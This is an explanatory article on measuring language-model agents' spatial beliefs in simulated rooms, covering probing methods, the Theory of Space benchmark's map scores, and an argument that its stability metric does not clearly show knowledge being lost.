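# Probing a Model's Spatial Beliefs Step by Step, and Whether the Probes Show Knowledge Degrading

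## Spatial beliefs, partial observations and three ways to probe them

A spatial belief is what an agent thinks the layout of its surroundings is, given what it has observed so far. Researchers mostly test for such beliefs in programs where a language model repeatedly chooses an action and then receives a description or image of what is now in view. Suppose one of these agents is in a room facing north, with a door three units ahead. It turns right, and the simulator reports a chair that is "front" and "near". It turns back to face north, walks to the door and goes two units further, into the next room, where a wall hides the chair. If a researcher now asks where the chair is, the model has to combine that one sighting with everything the agent has done since.

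### What the agent can work out from what it has seen

Partial observability is the condition in which each observation shows only part of the environment. A chess program sees the whole board at every move. An agent in a building sees a slice of one room. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, a test in which models explore simulated rooms, give the agent a field of view of 90 degrees and let it see into a second room only from the doorway. They write the agent's belief as

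B_t(S) ≈ P(S | h_t)

where S is a possible layout and h_t is the history up to step t, meaning all observations and actions so far. The right-hand side is the probability that a perfect reasoner would give to layout S after that history. B_t is what the model actually has, and the ≈ sign allows for the model doing worse. The idea is much older than language models: *Belief Memory* (2026) credits Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) with the standard definition, a probability distribution over hidden states conditioned on the observation history.

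The chair shows how the formula works. In the text version of *Theory of Space*, objects sit on whole-number coordinates, "front" means dead ahead, and "near" means at most two units away. If the agent starts at (0, 0), with x running east and y running north, the chair must be at (1, 0) or (2, 0). If every cell of a 20 × 20 map was equally likely before the sighting, the chair had 400 possible positions, or about 8.6 bits of uncertainty. The sighting leaves two cells, each with a probability of one half, so one bit of uncertainty remains.

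One more look, from the doorway at (0, 3) facing back south, would resolve the ambiguity. From there, a chair at (1, 0) is about 18 degrees to the left, which the simulator labels "front-slight-left", and a chair at (2, 0) is about 34 degrees to the left, which it labels "front-left". An agent that never looks back has at best an even chance of choosing the right cell. If it later puts the chair in the wrong one of these two cells, it explored too little, but its memory may be sound.

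Some systems store such probabilities explicitly. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one for a simulated 6 × 6 room, in which a program keeps the probabilities in a table that anyone can read. Once the agent has seen enough wall to determine the room's position, the program spreads probability evenly over the cells where a target object could still be, and rules out cells that turn out to be empty. When the object comes into view, the program assigns all the probability to that cell.

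An ordinary language model has no such table. It has the text and images of its conversation and the numbers it computes from them, so researchers have to infer its belief with a probe. "Belief" here refers to the probe's result. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that they use the word operationally, not as evidence of human-like cognition.

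### Frames of reference and the cognitive map

The chair's location can be described egocentrically, relative to the observer's position and heading, or allocentrically, in a frame that does not move with the observer. If the chair is at (2, 0) and the agent is at (0, 5), still facing north, the chair is five units behind the agent and two to its right. When the agent turns around, the chair is five units ahead and two to the left, but its allocentric position is still (2, 0).

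The agent's observations are egocentric, meaning that they locate objects relative to the agent. To merge them into one layout, the agent must convert each one using its own position and heading. If it is wrong about its heading, it will misplace every object it sees afterwards, even if it correctly judges where each one is relative to itself.

Psychologists make a related distinction between route knowledge and survey knowledge. Route knowledge consists of landmarks and turns as a traveller meets them. For example, the traveller knows that the chair will be on the left after they go back through the door. Survey knowledge is the view from above, which lets the traveller tell that the chair is south-east of the doorway without retracing any steps. Zhang and colleagues test both. One route question gives a series of moves from the starting point and asks where a certain object would then appear.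 One survey question asks for the coordinates of every object. Another asks for the order in which objects would appear straight ahead during a full turn on the spot if all the walls were removed.

The term cognitive map comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats in a maze learn more than a chain of responses to stimuli. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022), a chapter on the history of the idea, gives his two main observations: rats took shortcuts they had never practised, and well-fed rats that wandered through a maze without reward still learned its routes. A layout in a single frame explains both observations better than a memorised sequence of turns, because it contains relations that the animal never experienced directly. O'Keefe and Nadel later took the map far more literally, as a theory of what the hippocampus does, but tests of language models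 need only Tolman's inference. If a model has integrated its partial views, it should be able to place objects in a common frame even if it never saw them together, and the most direct way to check is to ask it for the map.

Asking a model for a map presupposes that it keeps one. Psychologists still dispute whether people and animals keep a unified map or a looser network of local distances and directions that need not be consistent with one another. A model could likewise have only fragments (chair to the right of the start, door ahead of it) and assemble them into a map when asked. A correct map therefore shows that the model had enough information and could combine it on request, but not that a finished map existed beforehand.

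### Written maps, answer probabilities and activations

Researchers use the word "probe" for three different measurements.

A written map is the layout a model produces in text when asked. Zhang and colleagues request one after every step as JSON, a plain-text data format. The map lists objects with their coordinates and headings, so a program can score it against the true layout. It measures what the model can state at that moment. The method only requires sending text and reading the reply, so it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

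A list of single positions cannot express uncertainty. The agent that never looked back from the doorway should split its belief about the chair evenly between (1, 0) and (2, 0), but the chair's entry holds only one pair of coordinates. The model may write (2, 0) now and (1, 0) a step later with no change in its evidence, and a scorer would record that as a correct entry becoming wrong. Zhang and colleagues also think that models can use more than they write down, and they call this possible difference the externalization gap.

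An answer-probability probe preserves the doubt. Before a language model emits a word, it computes a score for each candidate. The researcher asks a closed question, such as whether the chair is at (2, 0), permits the answers yes, no and unknown, and reads off the scores of all three. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

q(z) = exp(ℓ(z)) / Σ exp(ℓ(z′))

Here ℓ(z) is the score of answer z, and the sum runs over all permitted answers. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for yes, no and unknown become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities therefore show whether a model that answers "yes" is certain or only leans that way. Okcu and colleagues asked models in a small grid world 30 questions of this type, such as whether there is a wall directly to the left and whether the agent holds a key.

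This method needs access to the scores. Some commercial services return them, often only for the few most likely words. If the scores aren't available, a researcher can repeat the question many times and count the answers. The probe can miss the belief behind the action, because each question starts a separate computation on a new input, and the model may work out something that played no part in its earlier decision. For that reason, Okcu and colleagues excluded these answers from their main measure of consistency between belief and action.

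An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recover a fact from a model's activations, so the model doesn't have to be asked about it. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Okcu and colleagues recorded activations from gpt-oss-20b, an open model made by OpenAI, at the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt. They trained classifiers on 80% of the possible states of the grid and tested them on the other 20%, so that memorising states would not help. The probe for the agent's own position identified the exact cell in 34.8% of the tests, against 2.6% by chance with 39 cells, and its top prediction was within one step of the correct cell in 95.5%.

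That probe targeted the true position, whereas Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, probed for the belief itself. They fed six open models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an internal state that the letters reveal only in part. For such a process, one can calculate the correct probabilities over the hidden states after every letter, which are the P(S | h_t) defined above. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on model and process, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the beliefs were shuffled among the activations, the fit collapsed. The letter strings are not spatial, so the result shows that language models can carry a belief in this strict sense, but not whether they do so for rooms and chairs.

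Activation probes require access to the model's internals, which in practice restricts outside researchers to open models. They miss information that the classifier cannot read or that lies at a layer or token nobody sampled. On 15 states of the grid world, gpt-oss-20b answered every question about adjacent walls correctly, while classifiers scored between 73% and 100%, depending on the wall's direction and on whether they read the model's activations before or after its reasoning. A classifier can also recover a fact that the model never uses. To guard against that, Balcells and colleagues altered the activations along the directions their probes had identified. Inserting an unrelated belief made the model's predictions much worse, which is evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode. Decoding alone cannot provide that evidence.

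### Why finding the chair proves little

Sending the agent back for the chair would not reliably show whether its map is correct, though it would be a simpler test. An agent can reach the chair without a map, by luck or by searching every room in turn. It can also fail with a correct map because it plans a poor path or gives up early. Stanford AI Lab gives this reason for the map probe in its plain-language account of *Theory of Space*, saying that final answers alone leave the agent a black box.

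In the grid-world experiments, the model sometimes walks into walls even though it sees the entire grid at every step and so has nothing to remember. In three such decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. These cases illustrate failure despite correct information, but they don't show how often it happens.

Their measurements over 3,194 decisions are harder to dismiss. They compared each action with the best one available under the belief decoded from the activations, using values inferred from the model's own choices. The average shortfall fell from 0.467 for actions forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for actions taken after it. But the belief, as far as the probe could read it, became less precise, and the position probe's exact hits fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Anyone who inferred the belief from the behaviour would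 have wrongly concluded that it had become more precise.

### What would count as losing knowledge

A model's map may be worse at step 15 than at step 5 for several reasons, and only some of them count as forgetting. A model can only forget an object that was once in its map. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests models as they explore buildings during an evacuation alarm. The model writes out its full map every ten steps and again at the end, on a copy of the conversation that is then discarded so that writing the map does not influence the exploration. Suppose the model sees ten objects, eight appear correctly in at least one map, and six are correct in the final one. The model failed to record two objects correctly. It recorded two more and then lost them, so retention, the share of once-correct objects that are still correct in the final map, is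 six out of eight, or 75%. A score for the final map alone would be 60% and would not separate the two kinds of failure.

A model may also lose the evidence itself, because long episodes can outgrow its context, the material it can read when it answers, and older images then drop out. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku at the end of an episode. For objects whose images were still in context, both models gave positions with a median error of about half a metre or less. For objects whose images had dropped out, Terra mostly declined to answer, giving a position in only 14.6% of cases, with a median error of 1.4 metres. Haiku gave a position in 47.2% of cases, with a median error of 2.1 metres. Both models still had the written record of the agent's movements, but neither made up for the missing images with it. A score that treats a missing object and a misplaced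 one alike would not distinguish these two failures.

A model's answers to the same question can also vary. When Okcu and colleagues asked whether the key was next to the agent in a given direction, the model's single most likely reply was right 67.4% of the time. The most common of ten sampled replies was right 97.0% of the time, on the same questions about the same fully visible grid. One wrong entry in one map is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost knowledge. The evidence on step-by-step maps has to show whether a model that once placed the chair correctly, and can still read what it saw, later loses that knowledge, not just whether scores fall.

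## How a model is asked for its map at every step

To tell lost knowledge apart from poor exploration, a researcher needs to know what the model has seen, what can be inferred from that, and what the model writes down at each step. Zhang and colleagues use simulated buildings because the simulator stores the true layout and every observation.

### The rooms and what the agent can do

The main test has 100 scenes, each with three connected rooms of 6 × 6 grid cells and four objects per room. Every object has whole-number coordinates and faces north, south, east or west. The rooms never form a loop, so the agent can only return to a room through the door it left by. This makes the test easier in one respect, because the model never has to recognise a familiar room from a new entrance.

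The agent starts at a random position. It receives the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects in advance, but not their locations, so an agent that has found nine objects can tell that three are missing. It then has four actions for exploring:

- Goto takes it to an object that is currently in view.
- Rotate turns it on the spot by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Observe returns whatever lies within its 90-degree field of view.
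- Query returns the exact coordinates of a visible object.

A single query would settle whether the chair in the earlier example is at (1, 0) or (2, 0). To discourage models from relying on queries, Zhang and colleagues set a penalty of 2 for each query and 1 for each observation. The models rarely used queries, so the researchers measured efficiency in steps instead. Exploration ends when the agent decides to stop or after 20 steps.

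Every scene has a text version and an image version with the same layout. In the text version, an observation names each visible object and gives its direction, its distance and, where the agent can determine it, which way it faces. There are five direction labels, from "front-left" to "front-right". The distance labels cover wider ranges for objects further away, with "near" meaning up to 2 units, "mid" up to 4, "slightly far" up to 8, "far" up to 16 and "very far" up to 32. In the image version, an observation is a 384 × 384 pixel picture from ThreeDWorld, a 3D simulator. The model also receives two reference images. One shows coloured cylinders at known distances, so that the model can judge scale, and the other shows every object with its name and its front.

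The text and picture versions are difficult for different reasons. With text, the model doesn't have to recognise objects, but a label such as "near" could refer to several cells. A picture contains enough information to place an object exactly, if the model can extract it.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models and published detailed map scores for two, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran both at a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of each word partly random, so either model can produce different maps from the same input.

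### Who chooses the steps

In the active setting, the model chooses its own steps, so its map may be missing objects because it never looked where they were. In the passive setting, the model reads a log of observations collected by a scripted program, so every model works from the same evidence.

Zhang and colleagues wrote two such programs. SCOUT, which they use for the image version, looks in all four compass directions from its starting position, then enters the next room and does the same there, until it has observed every room. In the three-room scenes this takes about nine steps. The log is enough to draw an accurate map because pictures show distances directly.

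In the text version, one sweep would leave many objects, like the chair, with two or more possible cells. STRATEGIST therefore begins with a sweep and then keeps a list of possible cells for every object in the room. It picks the object with the longest list, moves to a viewpoint that should rule out as many of those cells as possible, and looks first in the direction with the most unresolved relations between objects. It leaves the room once every object has only one possible cell.

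A model's passive scores in text and in images are harder to compare because they come from different programs' logs of the same buildings. STRATEGIST's log, used for text, is more thorough than SCOUT's, used for images. Zhang and colleagues also ran SCOUT in the text version, so the two versions can be compared using the same explorer.

The lists of possible cells also provide a measure of how much an agent could know at any point:

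E = 1 − Σ log₂ max(1, C_i) / (N log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of cells where an object could be at the start (400, as in the chair example), and C_i is the number of cells still possible for object i. E is 0 if the agent has learned nothing and 1 if only one cell remains for every object. Suppose that eight of the 12 objects are down to one cell and four, like the chair, are down to two. Four bits of uncertainty remain out of about 104, so E is 0.96. If the agent has instead learned nothing about those four, E is 0.67.

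The AC-3 algorithm computes the lists. It removes a cell from one object's list if no remaining position of some related object is compatible with that cell, and repeats this until it can remove no more cells. It never removes the true cell, but it can leave cells that a complete search would exclude, so E may slightly understate what the observations imply.

E depends only on what the agent observed, not on anything the model wrote. A poor map with a low E suggests that the agent explored too little. If E is close to 1 and the map is still poor, the model had the evidence but did not turn it into a correct map. Zhang and colleagues mainly use E in the text version. For images, they instead measure coverage, which is how much of the scene the agent has observed.

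### One turn

Suppose the agent from the earlier example stands in the doorway at (0, 3), turns to face south and observes. In the text version, it learns that the chair is "front-left" and "mid", which fits (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 0). The first sighting, from the starting point, had narrowed the chair's position to (1, 0) or (2, 0), so only (2, 0) fits both observations.

The researchers now ask the model for two maps in JSON. The local map covers only what the agent can see from its current position, which is the origin. The chair is three units ahead and two to the left, so if x runs to the right and y runs ahead, it should be at (−2, 3). The global map covers everything the agent has seen since the start, including objects now out of view, and its frame stays fixed to the agent's starting position and heading. On this map, the chair should be at (2, 0).

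Asking for both maps helps locate an error. If the model misreads the observation, the local map is wrong. If it reads the observation correctly but loses track of having turned around, the chair's position is right on the local map but far off on the global one. Treating south as north would put the chair at (−2, 6).

In a separate request, the model receives a plan of the building without objects, marked with the agent's position and a set of candidate points, and has to pick out the points it has not yet observed. The text version of the plan is a grid of symbols that also marks the doors, and the image version is a picture from above. Stanford AI Lab describes this selection as part of the probe at every exploration step, together with the JSON map.

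After exploring, the model also answers questions about the layout. Each scene has three questions of each of nine types, for a total of 2,700 questions per setting. The answers are separate from the maps, so the researchers can check whether models with better maps also answer better.

### Scoring the last map

Zhang and colleagues' main score for the global map, correctness, is the unweighted average of three components. They calculate it from the last map, after the agent has stopped exploring, but they also plot how correctness changes over the steps.

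The first component is positional accuracy:

(K/N) · e^(−RMSE/L)

K is the number of objects the model lists, and N is the number of objects in the true layout. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared distance between the listed positions and the true ones. L is the root mean square of the objects' distances from the origin, so it measures the size of the layout. Dividing by L makes an error of one unit count for more in a small layout than in a large one.

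If the model lists nine of 12 objects with an RMSE of 1 and L is 4, the score is 0.75 × e^(−0.25), or 0.58. If it lists all 12 with the same RMSE, the score is 0.78. A missing object lowers the score by the same amount whether the model forgot it or the agent never saw it, so an actively exploring agent's score depends on both the quality of its exploration and the quality of its map.

Squaring the distances gives large errors extra weight. An RMSE of 1 can mean that all 12 objects are one unit off, or that 11 are exactly right and one is about 3.5 units off. Leaving out an object can even raise the score. If the other 11 are exactly right and L is 4, omitting the twelfth gives 0.92, while listing it two units from its true position gives 0.87. Omission scores higher whenever the object's error would exceed about 1.2 units. A model that lists only the objects it places with high confidence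 can therefore outscore one that gives a reasonable estimate for every object.

Directional accuracy, the second component, is the share of object pairs for which the map has the right direction from one object to the other. Twelve objects form 66 pairs. The benchmark divides the compass into eight sectors of 45 degrees, such as north and north-east, so a small error in position often leaves the direction unchanged. Facing accuracy, the third component, is the share of objects whose heading the model gets right. With four possible headings, random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

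The components respond differently to errors that affect the whole map. If a model puts every object one unit too far east, all directions and headings are still correct, positional accuracy is 0.78 with L at 4, and the average is 0.93. If the model is instead wrong about its initial heading and rotates the entire map by 90 degrees around the starting point, every direction and heading is wrong, positional accuracy drops to 0.24 with L measured from that same point, and the average is 0.08. A single mistake about the frame of reference can therefore produce a very low score, even though all the distances between objects are correct and rotating the map back by 90 degrees would make it perfect.

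### Scoring every turn

Four more scores track the maps during the episode. Zhang and colleagues report each score separately for position and orientation, averaged over turns and scenes.

The perception score compares the local map with what is in view, counting only objects seen for the first time at that step. In the image version, this tests whether the model can read a picture. In the text version, the description may be ambiguous, as it was when the chair was first seen, so a model that reads it perfectly can still score below 100% on position.

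For self-tracking, the program infers the agent's position and heading from the global map and compares them with the true ones. The mistake that put the chair at (−2, 6) was a self-tracking error.

Local-global consistency compares the model's local and global maps from the same turn with each other, not with the true layout. If the model misjudges the chair's distance and carries the same error into both maps, they still count as fully consistent. The score can therefore detect a failure to merge new information into the global map, but not a failure to perceive that information.

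The claim that spatial knowledge degrades is based on a score called stability. At every turn after the agent has seen an object, the program compares the object's entry in the map with its entry one turn before. Each comparison scores 1 if the entry is as good or better and 0 if it is worse, and stability is the average of these scores. The invented examples below give the distance between an object's entry and its true position in five successive maps, which allow four comparisons.

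| Error in five successive maps | Checks passed | Stability | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | wrong |
| 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | wrong |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 of 4 | 50% | correct |

An entry that is wrong from the beginning and never changes has perfect stability. One that is correct once and then wrong at every later step scores 75%, because only the initial drop fails a check. The entry that alternates between the right cell and a neighbouring one has the lowest stability, although it ends up correct. The size of a drop doesn't affect the score, since errors of one unit and five units each count as a single failure.

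Objects that the agent first sees earlier are also checked more times. In a ten-turn episode, an object first seen at turn 2 is checked eight times, and one first seen at turn 9 is checked only once. If all checks count equally, the average mostly reflects objects first seen early in the episode.

### Scoring the unseen points

For the points on the empty plan, Zhang and colleagues use F1, a standard score that combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the selected points that really are unseen. Recall is the share of all unseen points that the model selected. With P for precision and R for recall,

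F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If four of ten points are unseen and the model selects five points, three of them correctly, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. A model that selected all ten points would still have an F1 of 0.57, with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. An F1 value is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of the points was unseen, and that share shrinks as the agent explores.

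Zhang and colleagues call this score uncertainty, but it covers only whether the model can say which places it has not looked at. The model has no way to say that it saw the chair but cannot decide which of two cells the chair is in, and the procedure does not measure answer probabilities, which could reveal such doubt.

### Whether the model can read its earlier maps

When a model writes its map at turn 10, its nine earlier maps may or may not still be in its context, which affects what the stability score measures. If they are, the model can copy the chair's entry from one map to the next. High stability might then reflect copying, and an early error could persist because the model relies on its previous answer. A correct entry that turns wrong would mean the model changed an entry that was still in its context.

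If the model cannot see its earlier maps, it has to rebuild the entire layout from the observations each time. It then calculates the chair's position at turn 10 from a longer history than at turn 9, and the two positions can differ without the model having replaced anything. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent "frequently overwrites these verified facts", which fits better with a setup where the model can see its earlier maps.

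Zhang and colleagues do not make clear which arrangement they used. When they compare maps with answers to the layout questions, they average map correctness over five independent map runs per sample. Their dataset notes also describe the full evaluation as "explore + eval + cogmap", which suggests that the maps form a separate stage after the exploration. Both details make it plausible that writing a map does not influence the agent's later steps. But even in a separate stage, the model could write the maps one after another in a single conversation, with all its previous maps in view.

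The plan used for the unseen points raises a related problem. It shows the agent's position on a layout of the building, and the text version also marks the doors. If the plan stayed in the context during exploration, the model would have a floor plan from the first step and would no longer depend only on its own observations. La Malfa and colleagues' evacuation test avoids both problems by using copies of the conversation that are then discarded. For *Theory of Space*, it is unclear whether a falling score reflects changes to a map the model could still read or differences between maps it built from scratch.

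## What the step-by-step maps showed, and whether the scores mean lost knowledge

The claim that spatial knowledge degrades comes from the map scores of two models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues ran both in the three-room scenes, and their results include no later model. Each cell in the table gives the position score, then the heading score, in per cent. Perception covers how accurately the model places objects on its local map when they have just come into view. The last row is for the final global map.

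| Score | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72.4 / 33.5 | 68.5 / 43.8 | 86.8 / 100 | 88.2 / 99.9 |
| Local-global consistency | 58.7 / 57.9 | 68.3 / 52.9 | 86.0 / 96.4 | 84.8 / 91.6 |
| Self-tracking | 64.7 / 93.3 | 73.9 / 98.8 | 86.7 / 98.0 | 85.2 / 99.9 |
| Stability | 56.4 / 65.4 | 62.0 / 61.8 | 67.6 / 96.7 | 67.7 / 90.8 |
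| Final map | 42.0 / 20.2 | 62.5 / 32.2 | 75.1 / 91.0 | 75.5 / 92.5 |

With text, the two models' final maps score almost the same overall, at 80.0% and 81.4%. With images, GPT-5.2 drops to 32.2% and Gemini to 52.1%. Accuracy falls most for headings, and GPT-5.2's final maps get fewer of them right than random guessing would.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models perceive positions reasonably well at first, so the poor final maps must come from what happens afterwards. On their project page they write that "new updates corrupt earlier correct perceptions". Stanford AI Lab cites the stability scores of 56–62% for positions in images as evidence that beliefs about objects seen earlier degrade over time. The argument depends on the drop from perception to the final map and on the low stability scores, but both could have other causes.

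### The drop from perception to the final map

GPT-5.2's position score in images falls from 72.4% at first sight to 42.0% in the final map, but the first score counts only objects the agent has seen, while the final score divides by all 12 objects in the scene. If GPT-5.2 listed only seven of the 12, its score could fall to about 42% (72.4 × 7/12) without any entry becoming less accurate. For Gemini, one missing object would be enough to explain the drop from 68.5% to 62.5%, because 68.5 × 11/12 is about 63%.

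The score tables do not show how many objects the models listed, but the question about the objects' coordinates partly makes up for this. The models answered it both after exploring on their own and from a scripted program's log. The next table shows the results and the average across all nine question types.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
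|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, own exploration | 43.4 | 63.5 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| Coordinates, program's log | 64.8 | 67.2 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| All questions, own exploration | 46.0 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 81.5 |
| All questions, program's log | 57.1 | 60.5 | 90.4 | 86.5 |

When a program does the exploring and GPT-5.2 reads the complete log of images, its coordinate score rises by 21.4 points, to within 8 points of its perception score. Gemini's coordinate score ends up within 2 points of its perception score. These gaps are approximate, because the coordinate question may be scored somewhat differently from the maps, but most of GPT-5.2's apparent loss disappears.

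Part of that improvement could come from having less to remember, since the program that explores the image version needs about nine steps, whereas GPT-5.2 takes 17.2 on average. The text version is more informative because its program's log narrows each object's position to one cell. From that log, GPT-5.2 scores 96.3% on coordinates, above its perception score of 86.8%, because later sightings settle positions that the first sighting left ambiguous. At least in text and in buildings of this size, it can track positions through a complete log with very little loss.

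Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 tends to head for each new door as soon as it sees one, often leaving the current room partly unexplored, while Gemini usually turns and scans a room before moving on. GPT-5.2 is also worse at identifying the points it has not yet observed, with an F1 of 53.7% in images against Gemini's 70.2%, which may help explain why it leaves rooms unfinished. In text, both models scored higher with even the simpler program's nine-step log than with their own exploration. They averaged 83.9% and 86.7% on the questions with the log, compared with 72.0% and 81.5% without it.

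The same pattern holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 43.1% with the program's log of images and 29.6% after its own exploration. The open models do poorly either way. Three people who explored five scenes of each version averaged 96.4% on the image version in about ten steps, so the images contain enough information.

Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between reading a log and exploring grows with the number of rooms. GPT-5.2's gap in text grows from 14.5 points with two rooms to 18.4 with three and 20.5 with four. Gemini's gap grows in images, from 0.5 to 4.7 points, but shrinks in text, from 6.1 to 3.5.

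Exploration doesn't account for all of the decline in larger buildings. When GPT-5.2 uses the program's log of images, which covers every room, its average still falls from 59.3% with two rooms to 52.6% with four. Forgetting could cause this, but so could having to combine more views or having more objects to confuse.

### Errors that occur before any time has passed

If the model is wrong about where the agent stands, it will put a newly seen object in the wrong place on the global map even when its local map is perfect. The final score then includes an error the model made when it first added the object.

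The consistency scores suggest that this happens often. They compare the local and global maps from the same turn, so nothing has had time to decay. GPT-5.2 scores only 58.7% for positions and 57.9% for headings with images, compared with 86.0% and 96.4% with text. Much of the error that Zhang and colleagues attribute to later updates may therefore occur when the model first transfers an object to the global map.

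Zhang and colleagues do not consider self-tracking a main bottleneck. That is fair for the agent's heading, which both models get right more than 93% of the time, but they score only 64.7% and 73.9% on the agent's position in images. *What Lies Beyond the View*, a conference abstract on the same framework, gives self-tracking more weight, listing errors in updating the agent's own movement among the common failures.

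The models had little correct knowledge of headings in images to lose. GPT-5.2 gets 33.5% of them right at first sight, and guessing among four headings would get 25%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 11% of the headings. On the same assumption, Gemini knows 25%. A model that guesses each time will often replace a right heading with a wrong one, even though it never knew the right one.

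### What the stability score would be without any decay

To judge whether a stability score of 56% means the model loses almost half of what it knew, we need to know what a model would score if its maps varied at random but never got worse on average. Zhang and colleagues don't give this baseline, so the one below is a new calculation from their definition, not a published result.

Suppose a model draws the error of an entry afresh at every turn, always from the same distribution and regardless of the previous turn. The new error is then as likely to be larger than the old one as it is to be smaller. A check passes if the new error is smaller or equal, so the expected score is

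S = ½ · (1 − P(tie)) + P(tie) = ½ + ½ · P(tie)

where P(tie) is the probability that two successive errors are exactly equal. If positions can take any value, ties almost never happen and S is about 50%. If the model writes whole-number coordinates, ties are common. An entry that is exactly right half the time and one unit off the other half has a P(tie) of ½ and therefore an expected stability of 75%.

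Independent redrawing would produce the published position scores for images, 56.4% and 62.0%, if 13% and 24% of successive errors, respectively, were ties. It would produce the text scores, 67.6% and 67.7%, if about 35% were ties. These tie rates are plausible for maps on a grid, so independent redrawing could explain the position scores without any decay.

The scores do not rule out lost knowledge either, because the average doesn't show how individual entries change. A model scores 56% if it keeps 12% of its entries unchanged and redraws the rest, but also if it keeps 56% unchanged and makes the other 44% worse at every turn. In the first case the map is unsteady but as good at the end as at the beginning, while in the second almost half of it gets steadily worse.

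For headings, the result depends on how the program compares two wrong answers, which the published definition does not specify. If it measures the angle, a random guess among four headings has a ¼ chance of being right, a ½ chance of being off by 90 degrees, and a ¼ chance of being off by 180 degrees. Two guesses then tie with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 0.375, so the expected stability is 68.75%. If the program only distinguishes right from wrong, a check fails only when a right heading turns wrong. If p is the probability of a right heading, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 81.25% for random guessing and at least 75% for any p.

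The published heading scores for images are 65.4% for GPT-5.2 and 61.8% for Gemini. It is more likely that the program measures the angle, or counts an object that drops out of the map as having become worse, than that it only checks whether a heading went from right to wrong. Under that check, each of GPT-5.2's failures, which make up 34.6% of its checks, would need a heading that was right one turn earlier. But only 33.5% of its headings are right at first sight and 20.2% at the end, so nearly every right heading would have to turn wrong at the next turn and then become right again.

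Even for angles, both scores are slightly lower than pure redrawing would produce. Only three errors are possible (0, 90 and 180 degrees), so the chance of a tie is at least one third and the expected score is at least 66.7%. GPT-5.2 is so close to this minimum that the difference may not mean much. Gemini's 61.8% is about 5 points below it, which makes its headings the best candidate in the table for a real decline. However, objects that come and go between maps could also explain the shortfall, and Gemini's consistency score of 52.9% for headings indicates that it makes many of the errors when it first adds an object to the map.

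### Four histories of one entry

The stability score also ranks different kinds of error in an unhelpful order. The invented histories below extend the earlier examples to nine maps, which gives eight checks, and add the average error for the first three maps and for the last three.

| History | Error in nine successive maps | Stability | Early error | Late error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly wrong | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
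| Random variation | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Steady drift | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| One lasting error | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 88% | 0 | 4 |

The model loses a correct position in two of these cases, steady drift, which scores 0%, and the one lasting error, which scores 88%. Random variation, where the model loses nothing, scores between them. Comparing early and late errors separates the cases with a loss from the one without, because the average error rises only where there is a loss.

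The row with one lasting error is closest to what Zhang and colleagues describe, where a later update replaces a correct fact with a wrong one. If that happened once to every object and the error then stayed, stability would be near 88% over eight checks. At 56%, an entry gets worse in three or four of eight checks. Overwriting could explain this only if the model overwrote the same entry several times and mostly recovered the right position in between, in which case it probably never lost that position.

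This argument is strongest for headings. An entry that starts with the right heading can get worse at most twice without recovering, first to 90 degrees off and then to 180. GPT-5.2 fails about a third of its heading checks, so any object the program checks more than about six times must usually have recovered at least once. An entry's position, however, could move a little further from the correct one at every turn. But if most entries did that, stability would be well below 50%.

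The text scores suggest that positions are also unstable because the evidence leaves several possibilities open. The text states an object's heading outright wherever the agent can determine it, but gives its distance only as a range. GPT-5.2's stability is 96.7% for headings and only 67.6% for positions, in the same episodes and for the same objects. If the model were simply losing track of objects it had seen a while ago, heading stability should be low too.

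The three human participants also had trouble with the coordinate question in text, scoring 66.6%, lower than either model. They scored 100% when they could use instruments such as protractors and compasses. This suggests that precision was their main difficulty, although drawing a plan with these instruments would also have given them a record on paper.

### How a better belief can produce a worse entry

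Even a perfect reasoner would fail some stability checks when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a lamp is at (2, 1) in the first room of the chair example. From the doorway, it gets the same description as the chair did, so (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 0) are equally likely. A reasoner that must name one cell and minimizes expected squared error will choose (2, 1) because it is only one unit from each of the other two, and that happens to be where the lamp is.

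The agent later stands at (2, −1), facing north, and sees the lamp as "front" and "near". This rules out (1, 1) and leaves (2, 1) and (2, 0). The probability of the true cell has risen from one third to one half, so the belief has improved. But a reasoner that picks between the two remaining cells at random will write (2, 0) half the time and fail the check.

If the map allows fractions, the failure is certain. The best estimate after the first sighting is the average of the three cells, (1.67, 0.67), which is 0.47 units from the lamp. After the second sighting, the best estimate is (2, 0.5), which is 0.50 units away.

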